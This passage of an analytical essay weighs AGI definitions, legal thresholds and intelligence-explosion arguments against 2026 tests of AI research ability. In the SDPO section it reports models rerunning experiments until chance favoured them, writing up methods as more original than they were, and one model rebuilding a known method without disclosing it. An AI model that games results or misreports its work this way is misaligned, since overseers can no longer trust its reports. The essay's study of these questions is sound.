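The definitions disagree so much that it may be better to stop using the terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from reliability "comparable to" human intelligence to outdoing the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Some writers use AGI for what others would call superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) divides AGI into weak, partial and full grades, which correspond roughly to the abilities of average people, the abilities of experts, and autonomous work at or above expert level on nearly everything.

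Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the picture of intelligence behind the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. Even within one domain, a system might have a brilliant insight and then make a mistake that hardly any person would make. So testers shouldn't treat one silly error as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, or one brilliant result as proof that it has it.

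That is good advice for testers, but it doesn't rule out a definition of AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still use "general intelligence" for a capacity to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Burnell and colleagues' profiles can describe a strange intelligence, and a rule that requires a minimum in every faculty would exclude it until its weak areas improved. Strangeness does make it unreliable to test a few abilities and assume the rest.

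In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that definitions of AGI contain political choices about which abilities matter and whose work counts, even when the definitions look technical. OpenAI's definition, for instance, refers to "economically valuable work", which leaves out much of what people do for their families without pay. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to take part in these choices, and more attention to the social settings in which intelligence develops. Their objection is a strong reason to publish the list of tasks and explain who chose it, but not a reason to think that the resulting comparisons are false or meaningless. A council that consults residents about what makes a good school can still find that one school does better than another on every criterion the residents chose.

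In 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and three co-authors proposed a more practical alternative. They argued that people aren't truly general either, because evolution fitted them for a limited set of tasks. They suggested aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning specialised systems that adapt quickly and surpass people at important tasks. Like Chollet's definition, this focuses on how fast a system can learn rather than what it can do now.

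Under the new name, someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and "superhuman" still involves comparing machines with people. LeCun and his co-authors may be right that specialists are the better investment, but that depends on costs and results, not on how AGI is defined. If a company built a hundred specialists and connected them, customers would still want to know how much of a person's job the collection could do.

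*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that "AGI" is too vague to be useful for policy, since a system that can't fold clothes might not qualify but could still threaten national security. The paper reserves "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. For less capable systems, it proposes watching for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. Seven months later, Hendrycks and a larger group published their definition of AGI, which is compatible with this approach because it is meant to measure overall progress rather than warn of particular dangers.

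### Thresholds in contracts and laws

A vague definition of AGI becomes a problem when a contract depends on it. Fletcher and Khan describe how Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to leaked documents, the two companies had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Under later terms, independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Accountants can measure profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold may reward a company for delaying the announcement or keeping the term ambiguous.

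The same ambiguity arises in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he claims that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. GPT-4 scores 27 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which suggests that it was not. Yet Morris and colleagues' grid classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", and a lawyer could cite that label in support of the claim, although it is the lowest of five levels.

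In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. Including these traits makes sense, because a ban that applied only once a machine beat people at virtually everything would probably come too late to prevent such a machine. If one trait is enough, a court could apply the ban to a system because of a single strength, however weak it is elsewhere, without ranking it overall. A system with uneven abilities may avoid the ban if the law requires several traits together. A broad list of traits can also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would apply to today's AI.

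Other laws set thresholds for training computation instead of requiring a judgment about intelligence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵. Any two models can be compared by this measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

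The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor proxy for its ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent gains in capability. A fixed limit on computation therefore permits more capable systems every year. Capability scores don't have this defect, but Epoch AI's index, which rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in ten months, has no score that marks human level or danger. A regulator who wanted to use such an index would have to choose a threshold, and might do better to test directly for the abilities that cause concern.

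## Whether arguments about an intelligence explosion need a single scale

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Many warnings about superintelligence rely on some version of this argument. But if minds have no ranking by intelligence, it is unclear what each generation of machines would have more of.

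### AI, AI+ and AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
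2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

The third premise relies on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks an opponent's most promising reply is to deny this. If a 10 percent gain in one generation led to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point.

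Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and "can be compared between systems", since otherwise AI+ and AI++ would make no sense. AI+ relies on this assumption only weakly, since a machine that outperformed every human in every ability would qualify. AI++ requires more than a ranking, because its definition compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse.

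He also points out that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions help us compare mice with people, but few of us have intuitions about whether one superhuman machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

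### The explosion without intelligence

Later in the same paper, Chalmers rebuilds the argument without the assumption. He replaces intelligence with two specific abilities, G and H. G is an ability that helps to create systems with more of it, such as programming. H is an ability we care about for its own sake, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. The new argument is:

1. People can create a system with more G than people have.
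2. If one system has more G than another, the best system it can create also has more G, by at least the same proportion.
3. A large enough increase in G brings H up to any level we choose.
4. Therefore, without defeaters, G will rise far above the human level, and H will rise with it.

Suppose people can write a program whose programming ability is 1.1 times their own. By the second premise, that program can write one with at least 1.21 times human ability, and the next will have at least 1.33 times. After 49 generations, programming ability will be over 100 times the human level. If G must rise 1,000-fold for H to rise 100-fold, that rise in H will take 73 generations.

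This argument doesn't require weighing programming against music or interpreting pictures, so the middle version of the no-ranking claim, that no single ranking of minds is correct, doesn't defeat it. The strong version would defeat the argument if it ruled out comparing systems even on one ability, but people compare programmers all the time.

The new argument still needs a scale for G, because ranking systems in order is not enough. If successive systems scored 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on for programming, each would be better than its creator, but none would ever reach 2. Chalmers's formal version therefore uses ratios, which brings back the rescaling problem for a single ability. The problem is smaller in this case because some specific abilities have natural units, such as the time or computing power needed to get a result.

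G may also turn out to be several abilities. In its reply to Davis, MIRI suggests that programming might divide into searching for code that meets certain constraints and testing that code efficiently. To combine these abilities into a single scale, we would weight each one by how much it helps to build a better successor.

### Davis and Bostrom's equations

Bostrom expresses the explosion as a formula:

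rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the improving itself, its gains add to the optimisation power. One of Bostrom's example curves reaches infinity after 18 months.

Davis points out that these equations require intelligence to be a single quantity. Without that assumption, Davis thinks, Bostrom has much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence. Davis accepts Bostrom's claim that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse, but denies that it shows AI will take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. We know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about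 the thinking that all people share.

MIRI answers that Bostrom calls the single dimension a simplifying assumption and his equations "intended for illustration only". Bostrom says one could instead represent a system's abilities as "a hypersurface in a multidimensional space", in effect an ability profile. MIRI finds Chalmers's version, which uses programming ability, more plausible than Bostrom's. It also argues that a rough quantity can support a useful prediction. A Sumerian merchant who saw writing spread 5,000 years ago might have predicted that society's "knowledge level" would rise faster and faster. The prediction would have been roughly right, even though knowledge has no single scale either.

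MIRI's reply defends the possibility of an explosion but doesn't fully answer Davis's point about speed. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. It reaches 2 after 6 months and 10 after about 11 months, and passes every finite number before the year ends. Now replace each score I with 1 − 1/I, which keeps all the systems in the same order. The new score rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over the same year. The runaway curve came from the choice of scale, so it can't be a reason to expect anything dramatic at the end of the year.

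The question of how fast an intelligence explosion would happen still makes sense without the curve. MIRI asks whether decades, months or hours would separate an AI's first self-reinforcing improvements from superintelligence. Time already has a scale, and a list of tasks could define when superintelligence has been reached. But the answer can't be derived from the equation and would have to come from evidence about how hard AI research is.

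### Speed and orders of magnitude

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), by one of the two inventors of universal intelligence, asks what an intelligence explosion could mean and distinguishes it from a speed explosion. The argument for a speed explosion, as Chalmers presents it, starts from processors that double in speed every two years. If machines as capable as people take over the design work and run on the processors they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after six months. The total time never exceeds four years, though physical limits would eventually stop the process.

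The claim that minds can't be ranked on a single scale doesn't affect the argument from speed, because speed is a single quantity with a true zero. Davis objects that "all that running faster does is to save you time". MIRI replies that saving time is the worry, since a scientist who thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI grants that some work would still have to wait for slow physical steps, such as building a particle accelerator.

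Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. On his and Legg's measure it does, because no agent can score more than 1. An agent that scored 0.6 could never double its intelligence. But a limit on the score doesn't limit what a system can do. Chess programs that already won all their games against people went on improving against each other.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the claim needs a scale with a true zero, and general intelligence has no such scale. Thorstad mainly argues that such growth is unlikely, partly because exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

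That reason shares a weakness with the claim it opposes, because both depend on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Thorstad's other reasons include that good ideas tend to become harder to find and that one slow step could hold up the rest. These concern research effort and its results, so they don't depend on how we measure intelligence.

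The claims that people make about an explosion therefore need very different things:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | A measure of research output |
| A machine beats every person at each task on a list | A score for each task |
| AI goes from one milestone to another within a year | A test for each milestone |
| AI becomes 100 times as intelligent as people | A scale of general intelligence with a true zero |
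| Intelligence grows exponentially or reaches infinity | A scale of general intelligence, with a reason to prefer it to rescaled versions |

### A feedback loop measured in computing power

Economists have begun to study the feedback without a natural unit of intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, which has a true zero and rises as developers need less computation to train a model to a given level. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time has fallen by a factor of 700 since then.

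Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. With outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held fixed, progress in efficiency accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

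The direct effect is how much past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Suppose it is 0.3, and the product of the two links through capability is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so growth slows. If better models raised the product to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

Efficiency gains raise capability, and capability raises research productivity, so the units of capability cancel. Suppose a 10 percent gain in efficiency adds 1 point to a model's score on some index, and that point makes research 9 percent more productive. If we halve the size of the points, the same gain adds 2 points, each worth about 4.4 percent, and research still becomes 9 percent more productive. Uneven stretching of the scale also cancels if the steps are small. An explosion of efficiency is therefore possible whichever scale of capability we use, although whether capability itself would accelerate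 depends on the scale.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the feedback loop would sustain itself if one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual increase is about 9 percent. By this rough calculation, the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. Wen's survey of the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), similarly finds that systems can improve how they improve themselves in limited settings. Existing studies don't establish that they can do so at a reliably accelerating pace.

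### Measuring research taste

If the argument depends on a specific ability, researchers can test it directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. It has eight unpublished research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The system being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one each time, writes and runs the code. This separates judgment about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

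Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding system and limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the best expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model matches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The multiplier has a true zero and a practical meaning, since a lab with a researcher twice as efficient gets the same result in half the computing time.

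The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, mostly because of the experts' pay. In the best human runs, the experts took more care not to mistake chance for improvement. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

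How fast this ability is growing depends on which of two reasonable measures we use, even for the same set of runs. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months, or grown 16-fold a year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how soon each model reached them. On a scale where a weak starting solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, the leading models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, or grew about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration.

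Forecasts depend on this choice. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent growth in the compute multiplier into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. A forecaster using the final scores would have no reason to assume a sudden change of pace in December 2025.

The tasks are also easier to check than much real research. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts had seen the scoring method, so the comparison put the model at a disadvantage.

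### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can carry out a whole project and discover something new. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. The target was a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

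Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement. Both systems reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the methods sound more original and useful than they were.

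This is a demanding standard because Epoch AI compared the systems with a successful paper rather than with what a typical researcher would find with the same resources. A human team given 3,000 GPU-hours might well invent nothing as good as SDPO. But the difficulty of inventing a method doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also failed to match SDPO even though they were probably trained on the paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several poor results.

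Other tests also show large gains without new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions in TasteVal and found that all of them used only components already in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so tasks of this length may not require new ones.

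### Whether other abilities would follow

Once the argument no longer refers to intelligence, it depends mostly on Chalmers's third premise, that enough G brings H with it. He calls it a "substantive open question" how far various abilities will correlate. He finds it more plausible that science would improve along with a self-amplifying ability than that happiness would.

Results so far give the premise some support. Among the leading models in TasteVal, those with higher scores on Epoch AI's index also tend to have higher compute multipliers. But people trained all of these models to be good at many things. An AI system that optimised only its own research ability would not aim for that breadth, so correlations among today's models are weak evidence about what it would produce.

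A model's abilities can also be uneven within AI research. Fable 5.1's compute multiplier was about 1.7, which suggests that it designs experiments roughly as efficiently as the best experts, and perhaps more so. Yet it could not reproduce the gains of a method it had probably read about. G therefore involves more than one skill, and a model can have some without the others. If building a successor requires both well-chosen experiments and a new idea, a model that excels at choosing experiments may still need people to supply the idea.

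Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar split between the narrow abilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Because only the narrow abilities need to feed back into research, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad abilities lagged behind, perhaps because AI systems lacked the data to learn them. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would also extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

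Chalmers has a good reply to worries about correlation. A system with a lot of G doesn't need H itself, as long as it can create another system that has H. For example, a machine that can't interpret pictures could still train one that can. The Decoder reports an early example of one model training another. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a model called Luna from a fairly vague prompt. But Luna was smaller than Sol, and the argument depends on systems that can build something better than themselves.

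An explosion could also be dangerous without improving every ability. Someone worried about cyberattacks can let H stand for breaking into computers, which is close to programming and easy for a machine to practise because the result of an attack is clear at once. If the worry is a machine that could persuade voters or run a government, one must also show that those abilities would improve, and they are much harder to practise and check.
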